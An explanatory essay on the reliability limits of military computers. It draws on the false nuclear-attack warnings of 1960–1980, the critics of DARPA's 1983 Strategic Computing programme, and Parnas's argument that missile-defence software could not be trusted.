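# Reliability limits of computer systems in military and mission-critical use

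## What is a reliability limit, and what do three false missile warnings show?

The reliability of a computer system is the probability that it will do what is needed for a stated time under stated conditions. Armed forces use computers to watch for attack, pass orders and guide weapons, and a failure can do far more harm than the loss of the machine. Engineers improve reliability with better parts, spare machines, cleaner programs and more tests. A reliability limit, if one exists, is a ceiling that none of these methods can raise. American computer scientists argued in the 1980s over whether such a ceiling exists. The Pentagon was then funding two programmes that gave computers a large role in battle: Strategic Computing, a research effort in machine intelligence, and the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles.

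Designers begin with a simplified picture of the part of the world that concerns them, called the designers' model. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) gives the example of traffic lights that change when a detector under the road senses metal. The model includes cars but leaves out bicycles, so a cyclist whose bicycle contains too little iron may wait a long time. The designers use their model to write a specification, which states what the program is supposed to do, and programmers then write the program. A bug is a place where the program departs from the specification or from what its programmer evidently meant. Lights that showed green in all directions would have a bug. The cyclist's problem comes from the model instead, since the program does exactly what its designers wanted. A system's conditions of use are everything it meets in service, including its surroundings, inputs,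 operators and opponents. An unanticipated situation is a condition that the designers never considered.

Writers on the subject return again and again to three false warnings of nuclear attack, and they have not always told them accurately.

### Thule, October 1960

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System was a chain of radars that watched for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force study, planners asked in November 1957, weeks after Sputnik, for a network that would work in all weather and reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, with 100 per cent reliability as the goal. The first station, at Thule in Greenland, reached its initial operating state on 1 October 1960. Each of its four antennas was 165 feet high and 400 feet wide and swept the sky with two flat fans of radar energy, one above the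 other. When an object passed through the fans, a computer estimated its path.

On 5 October the moon rose through the lower fan and, about twenty minutes later, through the upper one. The display at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, went to alarm level five, the highest at the time. But the computer predicted no points of impact, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues report in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon, that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, did the same. Investigators later traced the echoes to the moon, and engineers changed the equipment so that lunar echoes no longer reached the computer.

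A radar measures distance by how long an echo takes to return. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, roughly eighty times as long as one from the edge of the Thule radars' range. Equipment not designed to handle such a late echo can match it to a more recent pulse and register the object as close by.

Later retellings added details to the story. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, Borning (1987) writes that the system announced a massive attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent". Smith describes a large contingent of missiles, a hurried conference, officers noting that Khrushchev was in New York, and an iceberg that cut the undersea cable when someone tried to override the alarm. His sources are newspaper stories of December 1960, by way of a popular book. The two official accounts of the alarm do not mention the percentage, the conference or Khrushchev.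 Ray does mention broken cables in those years, but he blames fishing trawlers. He also notes, as the popular versions do not, that Thule was in its first week, had months of checks ahead of it, and did not yet have the tracking radar intended partly to reduce false alarms.

Smith and Borning both say that nobody had thought of the moon. The official histories do not say so outright, though the circumstances fit. The 1957 requirement named meteors but not the moon, and the Pentagon's research and engineering directorate, DDR&E (1961), remarked that a radar echo from the moon had counted as an achievement only a few years earlier, whereas such echoes were now numerous and powerful. The designers' model seems not to have included the moon as a source of echoes, which hardly mattered until they built transmitters this strong.

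### NORAD, November 1979

By the late 1970s, infrared satellites and several kinds of radar fed the warning system. NORAD's computers combined most of the data and sent the results to SAC and the Pentagon's command centre. Doubtful signals were common. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, lists 1,544 routine "missile display conferences" among duty officers in 1979, and 78 more about signals that might have meant a threat to North America. The next level was the threat assessment conference, which brought in senior commanders. The highest was the missile attack conference, which included the president and which nobody had ever called.

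On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) includes the explanation that Harold Brown, the defence secretary, sent to President Carter. Brown wrote that a test scenario had got into the live display, which showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the mismatch within a minute, he wrote, and a threat assessment conference dismissed the attack in under six. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, has since reported that the screens showed 1,400 missiles and that NORAD concluded, eight minutes in, that an "attack was underway". This conflicts with the more reassuring account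 from Brown, who was responsible for the system.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that software simulating an attack was running on NORAD's computers as a test and passed into the regular warning display by a route that nobody could afterwards reproduce. It calls the version in most retellings, that an operator loaded the wrong tape, a distortion. NORAD's commander wrote four months later that he was not sure whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. The famous story that Carter's adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was phoned at night and told that 2,200 missiles were coming rests on a memoir by Robert Gates, later defence secretary. Gates may have combined two episodes, because the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* documents an early-morning call to Brzezinski's assistant William Odom about a different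 false alarm, off Oregon.

Brown forbade any connection between the test computer and the main system without warning and coordination, and NORAD then built a separate site for testing software. NORAD officers had asked for an isolated test computer before the accident, but their superiors had refused for lack of funds.

### NORAD, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, the display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later, more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. About a hundred bomber crews, by Borning's count, went to their aircraft and started the engines. SAC's screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched missiles. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers at every post soon concluded that the data were wrong because the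 sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the posts were seeing different numbers. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat.

NORAD left its machines in the same configuration in the hope of catching the fault, and on 6 June the false warnings returned and the crews started their engines again. Investigators blamed a 46-cent integrated circuit in the machine that packaged NORAD's results into messages. To show that the lines were open, this machine constantly sent messages in the form of an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The wrong digit was always a 2, not a random digit as Smith and Borning both write, but its place in the message and the command post that received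 it varied at random. The diagnosis is not certain. According to the National Security Archive, Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again in tests.

The remedies did not depend on the chip. NORAD removed missile counts from the line-check message, added programs that compared each outgoing message with its source, and gave its own staff their first display of what the other posts were receiving. SAC's duty officer, who had been under orders to alert the bombers at any indication of attack, now had to compare NORAD's figures with data directly from the sensors in most conditions.

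### Why the moon is the hard case

The chip failed as hardware parts do, at a rate engineers can measure. Standard error detection was an old and inexpensive protection, and Borning, in a shorter chapter with the same title as his article, called it a grave oversight to send reports of nuclear attack without it. The test data of 1979 reached the live screens through an operating mistake, or something close to one, and NORAD's own officers had foreseen the danger. A competent engineer could have listed both hazards, and someone with a budget could have dealt with them.

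The moon alarm has no such history. Neither official account mentions a broken part or a program that departed from its specification. The radars detected a large object rising through their fans, as their builders intended. Testers could have found the problem only if they had thought to test for the moon or happened to run the radar at moonrise. A reliability figure for Thule would not have covered this case either, because such a figure holds only under stated conditions, and nobody had included moonrise among them. Only the unanticipated situation raises the question of a limit, because engineers can reduce a hazard they have identified, often to almost nothing, but it is much less clear what they can do about hazards nobody has thought of.

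The sorting is rougher than it looks, because someone chose to make a line check look like an attack report and evidently did not anticipate a stray 2.

 Still, the cure for that mistake was already in the textbooks.

Congress's auditors made the same distinction before the computer scientists' dispute began. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) classed the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 as preventable. But the auditors wrote that errors like the one on 3 October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile, could happen again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

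These false warnings can be interpreted in two ways, and the early years at Thule fit both. One view is that they are ordinary errors that can be corrected. After the false alarm caused by the moon, passing vehicles and technicians' signal generators produced spurious signals, which suppression kits and screened rooms eliminated. Satellites and their fragments then set off alarms until a modification in July 1961 stopped them. Ray considered the false-alarm problem solved by the start of 1962.

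The other view is that no amount of care can eliminate such failures. Each of those repairs came after a false alarm, and none kept a different radar from misreading orbital debris in 1979. Smith concluded that there would always be another unforeseen event like the moonrise. Borning granted that better engineering could achieve a great deal, but held that nobody can foresee all the circumstances in which a complex system will be used. GAO reported in 1985 that NORAD had dealt with the causes of its false warnings and that the warnings "have not stopped". This supports the view less than it seems to, because new hardware faults would also cause false warnings to continue. The two views differ over how quickly unforeseen failures become rarer and how serious the remaining ones are, and three incidents are too few to settle the question.

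Military use makes the question more pressing, partly because an opponent deliberately looks for whatever the designers missed, whereas the moon set off the Thule warning by accident. Wainstein and colleagues noted that an enemy could deceive, black out or attack the early-warning radars, although such interference might itself reveal the attack. An enemy could also bypass the radars with low-angle missiles or weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union began testing an orbital system in the late 1960s.

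Realistic tests are also rare. Borning wrote that, as far as was publicly known in 1987, the American and Soviet warning and command systems had never operated with both sides on high alert, the condition they exist for. He could not find out whether Soviet computers had also raised false alarms. A Soviet false alarm from 1983 became public only later.

There may also be no chance to fix an error and try again. Thule's engineers had time to fix the moon problem because the false alarm had led to nothing. A missile from the Soviet Union would arrive in about half an hour, and one from a submarine sooner. In 1979 and 1980, officers could check sensors that showed no attack, and no crisis was under way. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whom the National Security Archive cites, argued that the same false alarms could have gone worse during a confrontation, or if they had coincided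 with Soviet missile tests. Hart and Goldwater also worried about a real attack arriving behind a stream of errors. They had noticed "an air of confusion" after the controllers recognised the June data as false, and they asked whether those controllers could have handled such an attack, and whether anyone could write checklists for every possible scenario.

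## What did critics of the 1983 Strategic Computing program object to?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the American armed forces, launched Strategic Computing in October 1983 to develop military computers that could see, understand speech, plan and reason. The founding plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million, with annual spending rising from $50 million in 1984 to $150 million in 1986. Most of the early money was for chips, new kinds of computer, programs and laboratory equipment. Military applications were allotted $48 million of the first $295 million, and DARPA valued them largely as hard problems that would advance the research.

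DARPA proposed one application for each service. The Army's was a driverless vehicle that would interpret its surroundings, plan a route and act on its own. The Air Force's was a "pilot's associate" that would help aircrew who had more data coming at them than they could absorb. The Navy's was a battle management system that would forecast events for an aircraft carrier and its escorts, suggest courses of action and give reasons for them. Beyond these demonstrations, DARPA hoped for fully autonomous vehicles on land, at sea and in the air that could carry out long reconnaissance and attack missions.

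DARPA justified the program by pointing to a weakness in existing computers. Faster weapons had sped up battles, so armed forces relied more on computers to keep up. But battles were also becoming less predictable, and computers with fixed program logic could not adapt well to "unanticipated enemy behavior in the field". DARPA thus already accepted much of what its critics would say about the computers of 1983, but it thought machine intelligence would solve the problem.

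### The radar that lost four aircraft

DARPA illustrated the weakness with a case from a recent war, which it did not name. One side had a radar that found and tracked aircraft automatically. Its designers meant it to follow every manoeuvre, recognise countermeasures and ignore decoys. The other side had the same radar. Its pilots approached in groups of four and broke away in four different directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the group's centroid, or average position, which would have been empty sky as the aircraft spread out, until it had lost all four.

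Once someone had diagnosed the problem, the fix was logically simple, but the troops had no way to install it. Engineers at home recreated the situation, wrote and tested new software, and sent it out by air. Even as a crash effort, this took several days.

Nothing in DARPA's account suggests a bug. The designers' model of an air attack apparently did not include a group splitting up, much as the model at Thule did not include the moon. These pilots, however, chose their manoeuvre, and may well have practised it against their own radar first, though DARPA did not claim so.

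DARPA's proposed remedy was the expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. In the agency's own example, a programmer might ask how someone finds the way through a city with a map and landmarks, then write the answer as a long list of rules of the form "if this is so, do that". *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), a report by the Pentagon's scientific advisers on the Defense Science Board, calls such a collection of rules and facts a "knowledge base". A separate part of the program finds and applies the rules that fit the situation, and the conclusions may trigger further rules. Because the rules are separate from the code that applies them, people can change one rule without rewriting the rest of the program. The program can also list the rules it used to reach a conclusion.

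DARPA wrote that quick changes to the knowledge base would make it easier to adapt to cases like the "radar problem". For example, someone could have given a radar of this kind a new rule to follow every echo when one spreads into several. That seems plausible, and it would be useful because an army could correct its radar in an afternoon instead of waiting days for a delivery from home.

But this claim is only about repairing the system after it fails. Somebody still has to notice the failure, understand it and think of the rule, and by then the four aircraft have got through. A rule-based radar would probably have lost them the first time too, unless its experts had foreseen the manoeuvre or written a more general rule that covered it. DARPA had set out to build computers that would direct actions robustly in unpredictable situations, and its own example does not show one doing so. Faster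 repair may be most of what matters to an air defence unit that faces the same enemy next week, but it would help very little against a nuclear attack.

### Who the critics were

The objection that bears most directly on reliability came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). In *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, Finn and DuPont (2020) trace the group to an electronic mailing list about nuclear war that Severo Ornstein and others started in 1981 at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, California. Military money dominated American computer science at the time, and some researchers went to Xerox partly to avoid applying to DARPA. Ornstein himself had worked early in his career on SAGE, a computer network for air defence. The group chose its name in the summer of 1982 and was incorporated in March 1983, according to SNAC's archival record *Computer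 Professionals for Social Responsibility*. Its first president was Brian Smith, who later wrote *The Limits of Correctness*.

CPSR modeled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility, and its members likewise spoke as experts, though not all of them were comfortable doing so. Finn and DuPont describe internal discussions, often led by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, about whether to argue that military computing was wrong or only that it would not work. The published arguments were mostly technical.

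The Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, a notice of the closure of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), gives Strategic Computing as the reason for the group's launch in 1981. That cannot be right, because DARPA's plan came two years later. CPSR's members were already worried about computers and nuclear war before they began criticising DARPA's programme.

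### The assessment by Ornstein, Smith and Suchman

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman wrote their assessment of the plan in 1984. *Communications of the ACM*, a leading journal for computer scientists, published it in February 1985, and the magazine *Computers and People* (1985) reprinted it in its May–June issue.

Critics of the program began with changes in warfare. Weapons had become more powerful, planning had moved further from the fighting in time and distance, and everything happened faster. A miscalculation could therefore do more damage and leave less time to stop it. The critics then restated DARPA's argument that the country needed much better computers. According to that argument, faster battles pushed commanders towards computers, but existing computers could not handle the uncertainty, so commanders had to rely on people, who could not cope without computers either.

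Three critics objected to the program's promise of a machine that could make reliable decisions in conditions where people and existing machines cannot. They argued that if neither can, perhaps nothing can, and that the promise gives politicians and the public a false sense of security.

The critics' main premise was that any computer system, with or without AI, can respond appropriately only in a limited range of situations. As evidence they cited the false missile warnings caused by the moonrise, a flock of geese, the failing chip and, in their account of the 1979 alarm, a wrong tape. They wrote that disaster had been prevented chiefly by people with judgement and common sense, who had so far always had enough time to step in. DARPA's plan would reduce those people's role.

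DARPA had already made the obvious reply, that if common sense saves the situation, it should be built into the machine. DARPA listed common sense among the things that expert systems could already "mechanize", and wrote that the methods for doing so had solidified.

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman answered with the example of giving a friend directions to your house. You do not explain what to do about a fallen tree, a road accident or a flat tyre. You rely on your friend to deal with whatever comes up, using knowledge that could come from anywhere in a lifetime's experience. Nobody can say in advance which knowledge will matter, and people mostly do not notice that they are using it, so they cannot simply recite it to a programmer. They concluded that this undermines any attempt to write common sense down as rules. They thought the expert systems of the day had less common sense than a small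 child. An AI system would therefore be as liable as any other computer to do something strange when something unanticipated happened, and DARPA itself had identified unpredictability as the great difficulty of modern war.

This is a good argument against expert systems, the method DARPA was promoting. An expert system contains what its experts thought to mention, so its rules tend not to cover situations they did not foresee. A very large set of rules might cover a great deal, but the system would have no obvious way to recognise a case the rules did not cover.

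The fallen tree example is a weaker argument for the premise about "any computer system". The difficulty it describes arises because people have to put their knowledge into words, and a machine that acquired its knowledge in some other way might avoid it. DARPA listed machine learning among its aims, though as something at an early stage. Whether systems that learn from data cope better is an empirical question that nobody could have settled in 1984. In 1985, Smith made a more general argument that applies to any program that acts on a model of the world, however it acquired that model.

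The reprinted text of the assessment also draws no explicit line between the limit it describes and errors that further development would remove, though this distinction needed the most care. It lists the moonrise with a broken chip and an operator's mistake, and calls it a case of "software inadequacies", which invites the answer that engineers can write better software. The argument about common sense needs only the moon and the geese, and would have been stronger without the other examples.

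Finn and DuPont blur the same point in the opposite way, by saying that CPSR's members opposed both Strategic Computing and missile defence because the systems were likely to contain software errors. Errors were part of the objection, but the fallen tree is a different problem, because a program could match its specification in every detail and still have no useful response to one.

### What they opposed, and whether DARPA had proposed it

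In their assessment of the program, Ornstein, Smith and Suchman objected to greater reliance on automated decisions in critical military situations, above all where nuclear weapons were involved. They did not claim that people would decide well in those situations. They thought the problem was political, and that the pursuit of superiority through new weapons had helped to create it. They wrote that they had no quarrel with the underlying research or with military projects as such, and they called AI a new and important technology.

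The critics said that DARPA's plan clearly extended to the control of strategic weapons. They quoted an alarming passage in which DARPA wrote that a defence against nuclear missiles would have to react so fast that "almost complete reliance" on automated systems was likely, while the factors affecting its decisions would be very complex and unpredictable. But the passage comes from a chapter on the difficulties facing the armed forces, directly after a remark that commanders were worried about what autonomous systems might do as peace turned into war. None of the three funded applications involved launching or intercepting nuclear missiles. Bad advice from the pilot's assistant could endanger the pilot and perhaps other people nearby, but the pilot could ignore it.

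On this point the critics read more into the plan than it contained, though events soon gave their reading some support. In December 1984 the Defense Science Board named ballistic missile defence as one of the seven applications of advanced computing with the highest military payoff. Its chairman added that DARPA had taken up three of the seven and was "actively considering" the others.

Critics had two further objections, which concerned their own profession more than the battlefield. The first was that DARPA intended to tie research closely to military needs and strict timetables, giving researchers less freedom than before to choose their own direction. The second was that AI researchers had encouraged inflated hopes. In the 1950s many people had expected fully automatic translation within a few years, and in 1984 it still did not exist. The critics wrote that when a program failed to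 "understand" or "reason", researchers tended to redefine the word to fit what the program could do, and policymakers then took the word in its ordinary sense.

### Other objections

Jonathan Jacky also criticised the profession. He explained AI and software reliability to the general public in *The Atlantic* in 1985, and contributed a chapter on Strategic Computing to the book *Computers in Battle* in 1987. *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, his look back on these writings, says that DARPA had done more than anyone to launch American computer science but had then turned "militant and politicized". He writes that the Pentagon's advocates blustered and that its apologists among computer scientists offered rationalisations and evasions. This may explain why the public heard so little doubt from people who were in a position to feel it. But it is evidence about motives, and a scientist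 who depends on DARPA's money can still be right about what a machine will do.

*There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, a British statement on computers in nuclear weapons systems, similarly attacks the assumption that expert systems could play a crucial role in the decisions that lead to firing missiles. It was written with Europe in mind, where both alliances had installed nuclear missiles within eight minutes' flying time of their targets. The short flight time strengthens the American argument about time, because people had needed minutes to cancel the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and eight is not many more than they had used.

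Some objections concerned economic policy rather than reliability. DARPA had promised American industry benefits comparable to those from replacing the vacuum tube with the transistor. According to Newman (1984), in *Strategic Computing in the New York Review of Books*, Emma Rothschild, who taught at MIT, cited the programme as an example of misdirected economic policy. David Parnas, who argued against missile-defence software in 1985, distrusted AI built from rules of thumb because its builders found the rules by trial and error and could not say when they would fail.

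### The replies

Most of DARPA's side of the argument is in the plan itself and in the public statements of the agency's director, Robert Cooper. His best-known statement, which did not help his case, came in April 1984, when he appeared before senators with President Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, and the head of the Strategic Defense Initiative. As Ornstein, Smith and Suchman retell it from the *Los Angeles Times*, the officials acknowledged that lasers in space would have to fire at Soviet missiles so soon after launch that the White House might not have time to decide, and a computer might have to decide instead. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president. Keyworth said that he certainly had not. Senator Joseph Biden then began to ask what would happen if the president himself made a mistake. "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake,"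 Cooper said. Biden replied that he did not want Cooper running the programme.

The critics took this remark as a sign that DARPA's director believed computers could take over critical decisions and also correct human judgement. He may have believed that, but this was a single remark about a different programme, made under hostile questioning, and the written plan is more cautious in places. DARPA expected machines to free people to set objectives and "render judgments". But elsewhere in the same chapter it wrote of complex tasks done "with complete autonomy", so a reader could find support for either view of its intentions.

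A Defense Science Board task force led by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg judged DARPA "absolutely right" to drive its research with three specific problems, but it also found that expert systems were far from ready for life-or-death use. A typical laboratory demonstration used about 100 rules and could take a day to respond. A system for life-or-death use would need about 10,000 rules and have to answer within a second. The task force warned that collecting so many rules might cost more than everything else combined, because it meant understanding the human behaviour the machine was supposed to reproduce. It recommended research on programs that would build up their own knowledge by reading texts, without human help.

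This comes close to the critics' view of the difficulty. The task force treated collecting the rules as enormously expensive, while Ornstein, Smith and Suchman doubted that anyone could finish it at any price. Task force members disagreed mainly about how soon the applications would arrive, and some feared that premature expectations would distort the Pentagon's purchases over the next decade. They also disagreed about whether autonomous vehicles would be useful in combat. The critics' case depended on what a system with 10,000 rules would do in a situation that none of them covered, which the executive summary does not address.

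Mark Stefik, an AI researcher who worked at the same Xerox laboratory as the critics, reviewed the programme in *Communications of the ACM* in July 1985 and found it flawed but basically sound. His assessment conflicts with theirs less than it seems to, because the critics had said explicitly that the research itself was not their concern. Strategic Computing could be a sensible way to spend money on research, as Stefik thought, while its products remained unfit to make decisions about nuclear war.

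### What became of the three applications

The programme lasted about ten years, but its outcome is an uncertain guide to who was right, and the principal history needs to be read with some care. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) began as a DARPA commission, but the agency later withdrew its support. By Roland's account, DARPA had realised that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and an unfavourable one would be useful to its enemies. The historians never got all the records they had asked for. Most veterans of the programme believed that it had made a historic contribution to computing, but even they disagreed about its goals and what it had achieved.

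None of the three applications became what DARPA had described in 1983. In 1985 the land vehicle, a large eight-wheeled robot, followed about a kilometre of road at roughly walking pace on a test site near Denver. It later went further and faster, and sometimes left the road. But shadows, a low sun or dirt on the tarmac could cause errors in the program that detected the road's edges, and the Army never put the vehicle into service. The pilot's associate never progressed beyond flight simulators. The naval project had the most practical result, because staff at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters used some of its expert systems as planning aids.

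The vehicle's trouble with shadows looks like a smaller version of the moonrise incident. Its builders made assumptions about how a road would look, and the real road repeatedly failed to match them. The trouble also looks like ordinary development work, in which engineers find and fix such problems one at a time. Ten years of low-speed trials could not show whether new problems would ever stop appearing.

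Management may have affected the result as much as any limit on machines. Roland and Shiman list seven heads of DARPA between 1983 and 1993, one of them acting, and the office in charge of computing changed its name and structure twice, which is enough turnover to disrupt most ten-year plans.

The outcome supports the critics' complaint about inflated promises, since in 1983 DARPA had described the methods for mechanising common sense as already settled. It is much weaker evidence about the limit itself. No enemy studied these systems for weaknesses, as the pilots in DARPA's example may have studied their radar. The part of the programme that people used, the planning aids in Hawaii, left the decisions to staff officers, an arrangement that Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had never opposed.

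## Why did Parnas say missile-defence software could not be trusted, and how was he answered?

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) left much less room for human judgement than the planning aids in Hawaii. In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and the Pentagon created the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to look for one. Its planners planned several layers of sensors and weapons, in orbit and on the ground. Battle-management software would coordinate the layers by tracking targets, assigning weapons to them and judging the results.

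Missile-defence software would have very little time to act. According to the *Summer Study 1985* of the Eastport Study Group, which advised SDIO on computing, a missile is easy to see and fairly easy to destroy in its boost phase, the few minutes when its engines are burning. It then releases a carrier that sends out about ten warheads and perhaps many decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The last chance to hit a warhead, as it falls through the atmosphere, may last 40 seconds. According to Adams's 1990 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a large attack could involve thousands of missiles, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys. A 1983 Pentagon study estimated that the software would need 10 million lines of code, and some analysts later put the figure above 40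 million.

David Parnas was one of nine scientists on the advisory panel, which paid $1,000 a day. He had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft and was still a consultant to the Navy. On 28 June 1985, after the panel's first meeting, he resigned and sent SDIO eight short essays explaining why. Mohr (1985) first reported the resignation two weeks later in the *New York Times* article *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*. Parnas did not object to all weapons research, which made him harder to dismiss than the critics at Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility.

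### Why a program is harder to test than a beam

Most products of older branches of engineering work when they reach the customer, whereas most software arrives with bugs. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) attributed this difference more to mathematics than to bad programmers. Continuous functions describe the behaviour of most traditional machines and structures, so a small change in input causes a small change in output. Suppose a steel beam never bends by more than K additional millimetres for each extra tonne. An engineer who measures how far it bends under 10 tonnes then knows, to within K millimetres, how far it will bend under any load between 9 and 11 tonnes. A few such measurements can cover the whole range of loads.

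Programs offer no such guarantee. One that tracks 1,000 objects correctly may fail at 1,001 because a programmer set aside space for 1,000.

If a machine has only a few distinct states, engineers can test them all. Computer chips have far too many, but manufacturers build them largely from copies of small circuits and can test each kind of circuit exhaustively. Programs seldom have such a repetitive structure. Even a program that took three 32-bit numbers as input would have 2^96 possible inputs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need about two and a half trillion years to test them all.

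Parnas slightly overstates the contrast between software and other engineering. A continuous function can rise very steeply, and a slender column that holds one load may buckle under a slightly heavier one. Some missile-defence software, such as the calculation of a ballistic path, would also behave smoothly over wide ranges of input. But Parnas's point applies fully to battle management, which consists largely of all-or-nothing decisions about whether an object is a warhead and which weapon should fire at it.

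### Six features of the system

The continuity argument applies to all software, including programs people happily depend on every day. To show that missile defence would be worse, Parnas described six features of the proposed system.

Nobody could know before the battle exactly how the enemy's missiles and decoys would look or move. Programmers have to make assumptions about this to decide how the software recognises a target, how often it takes measurements and how it filters out noise. If the enemy changed those characteristics during the battle, Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors". Much the same problem had caused DARPA's radar to lose track of four aircraft when their pilots did nothing more than fly differently.

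The attacker could also jam the links between computers or destroy some of the equipment, so no one could know which parts of the system would still be working. Programmers knew something about writing software that keeps running after losing a few components, but Parnas had seen this succeed only where past experience showed which components were likely to fail, failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. A nuclear attack would meet none of these conditions.

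A realistic test of missile-defence software would require a realistic attack. Parnas wrote that nobody had ever installed a large software system without extensive tests under realistic conditions. Even minor changes to a military aircraft's software went through ground tests and then flights under near-combat conditions, and bugs still turned up in battle.

There would also be no time for repairs, because a missile attack might be over in half an hour. Other military software had been debugged in the field. Helicopters carried programmers out to Navy ships to fix software at sea, and trucks that had held computers in Vietnam still had debugging notes on their walls.

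The software would also have to finish its calculations by fixed deadlines. Programmers usually ensure this by working out the heaviest possible load and scheduling for it in advance. In missile defence, the attacker would determine the load, and damage to the system would determine how much computing power remained to handle it.

Finally, each sensor and weapon would contain large programs of its own, and engineers would keep modifying these parts separately for years after the first ones were in place. In Parnas's experience, software became harder to build as the number of such parts grew, and harder still when the connections between them changed.

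Parnas drew two conclusions from this. The first was that nobody would ever be able to believe "with any confidence" that the system would work. He told Mohr that the worst thing was that "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it". The second was that he could not build it himself, even with all the resources he wanted, and he did not expect 20 years of research to change that. The first conclusion has better support, because most of the six features make it hard to find out whether the system would work. A defence might work on the day even if nobody had good reason to rely on it beforehand.

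### Why better methods would not be enough

Parnas argued that programming is a craft of trial and error, and that this is how much software becomes reliable enough to use. Programmers, he said, expect their first version to be wrong and spend at least as long testing and correcting it as they spent writing it. Companies release a program when the rate of new errors found in testing has fallen to a level managers accept. Users then find more errors, and programmers correct those too. A missile defence would skip this last stage, which he believed made software reliable.

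Parnas had tried to improve on this process himself. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to rebuild a working real-time program by the best academic methods, so they could compare the two versions. His team wrote complete requirements before designing anything, divided the program into modules that hid their inner workings from one another, and specified each module precisely. The project was supposed to take two to four years and was still going in 1985. It showed that much of the academic advice could be followed, with considerable effort, and that doing so reduced errors but didn't eliminate them. Good design also turned out to depend on having built something similar before. The team struggled, for example, to hide the mathematical model of the Earth's shape inside a single module because no one had tried it before, and no one had experience of managing a battle against nuclear missiles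 either.

Parnas did not think expert systems would solve the problem. He distrusted rules of thumb in general, and he observed that an expert system needs an expert to copy. He doubted that any human could look at objects coasting through space and reliably pick out the warheads. He was equally doubtful about automatic programming, in which a computer turns a description of the task into a program, because it would need a trustworthy specification to start from. A mathematical proof that the program was correct would need one too.

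Parnas's account of how software matures fits the history of NORAD's warning system, where engineers removed one cause of false alarms after another over twenty years. It is less well supported as a general rule, because it rests mainly on his own long experience and that of his colleagues, and he gave no figures for how reliable large programs were when first used. His opponents could reasonably ask whether a different kind of system would need less correction.

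### The panel's answer

The panel carried on without Parnas as the Eastport Study Group and thanked him in its report of December 1985. Its members accepted much of what he had said. They wrote that software of this size was bound to contain errors, that only a war could test the whole system, and that no breakthrough would let anyone write 10 million lines without a mistake. They did not expect artificial intelligence, automatic programming or proof to be sufficient. They still concluded that the software could be built with technology that engineers could develop within several years.

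The panel thought that whether the software could be trusted depended on the design of the defence. The companies working for SDIO had chosen their weapons and sensors first and treated the software as an accessory that would cost less than 5 per cent of the total. Some proposals would have given every sensor and weapon access to a shared picture of every object in the sky. The panel considered such plans unworkable because they required software too complicated to test.

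The panel proposed a system more like an army, in which a general does not direct each soldier. A few satellites near one another would form a battle group. They might exchange detailed measurements every hundredth of a second and send a summary up the chain of command every second or so. This can work because missiles move slowly compared with radio signals, and a satellite does not immediately need details of a fight far beyond its range. In the panel's preliminary simulations of the boost phase, weapons that chose their targets independently needed only about 20 per cent more shots than perfectly coordinated weapons to destroy the same number of missiles. The extra shots seemed acceptable in exchange for simpler software.

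Looser coordination would also make tests more informative. If each group can fight alone, engineers can test one group and infer how the others will perform. The panel pointed out that the United States already trusted its own nuclear missiles on this basis. Nobody had fired all of them at once, but if one type hit its target in 16 tests out of 20, planners could expect about four-fifths of that type to do so in a war.

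This is the best reply to Parnas, but it holds only if the interceptors fail independently. Suppose that 1,000 interceptors each have an 80 per cent chance of working. If they fail independently, about 800 will work, and the number will almost never drop below 750. Now suppose instead that they share a flaw that has a one-in-five chance of disabling them all in any attack, and that they otherwise work perfectly. The average is still 800, but in one attack out of five none of them will work. Testing interceptors one at a time will not reveal the difference if the flaw appears only under conditions that the tests leave out.

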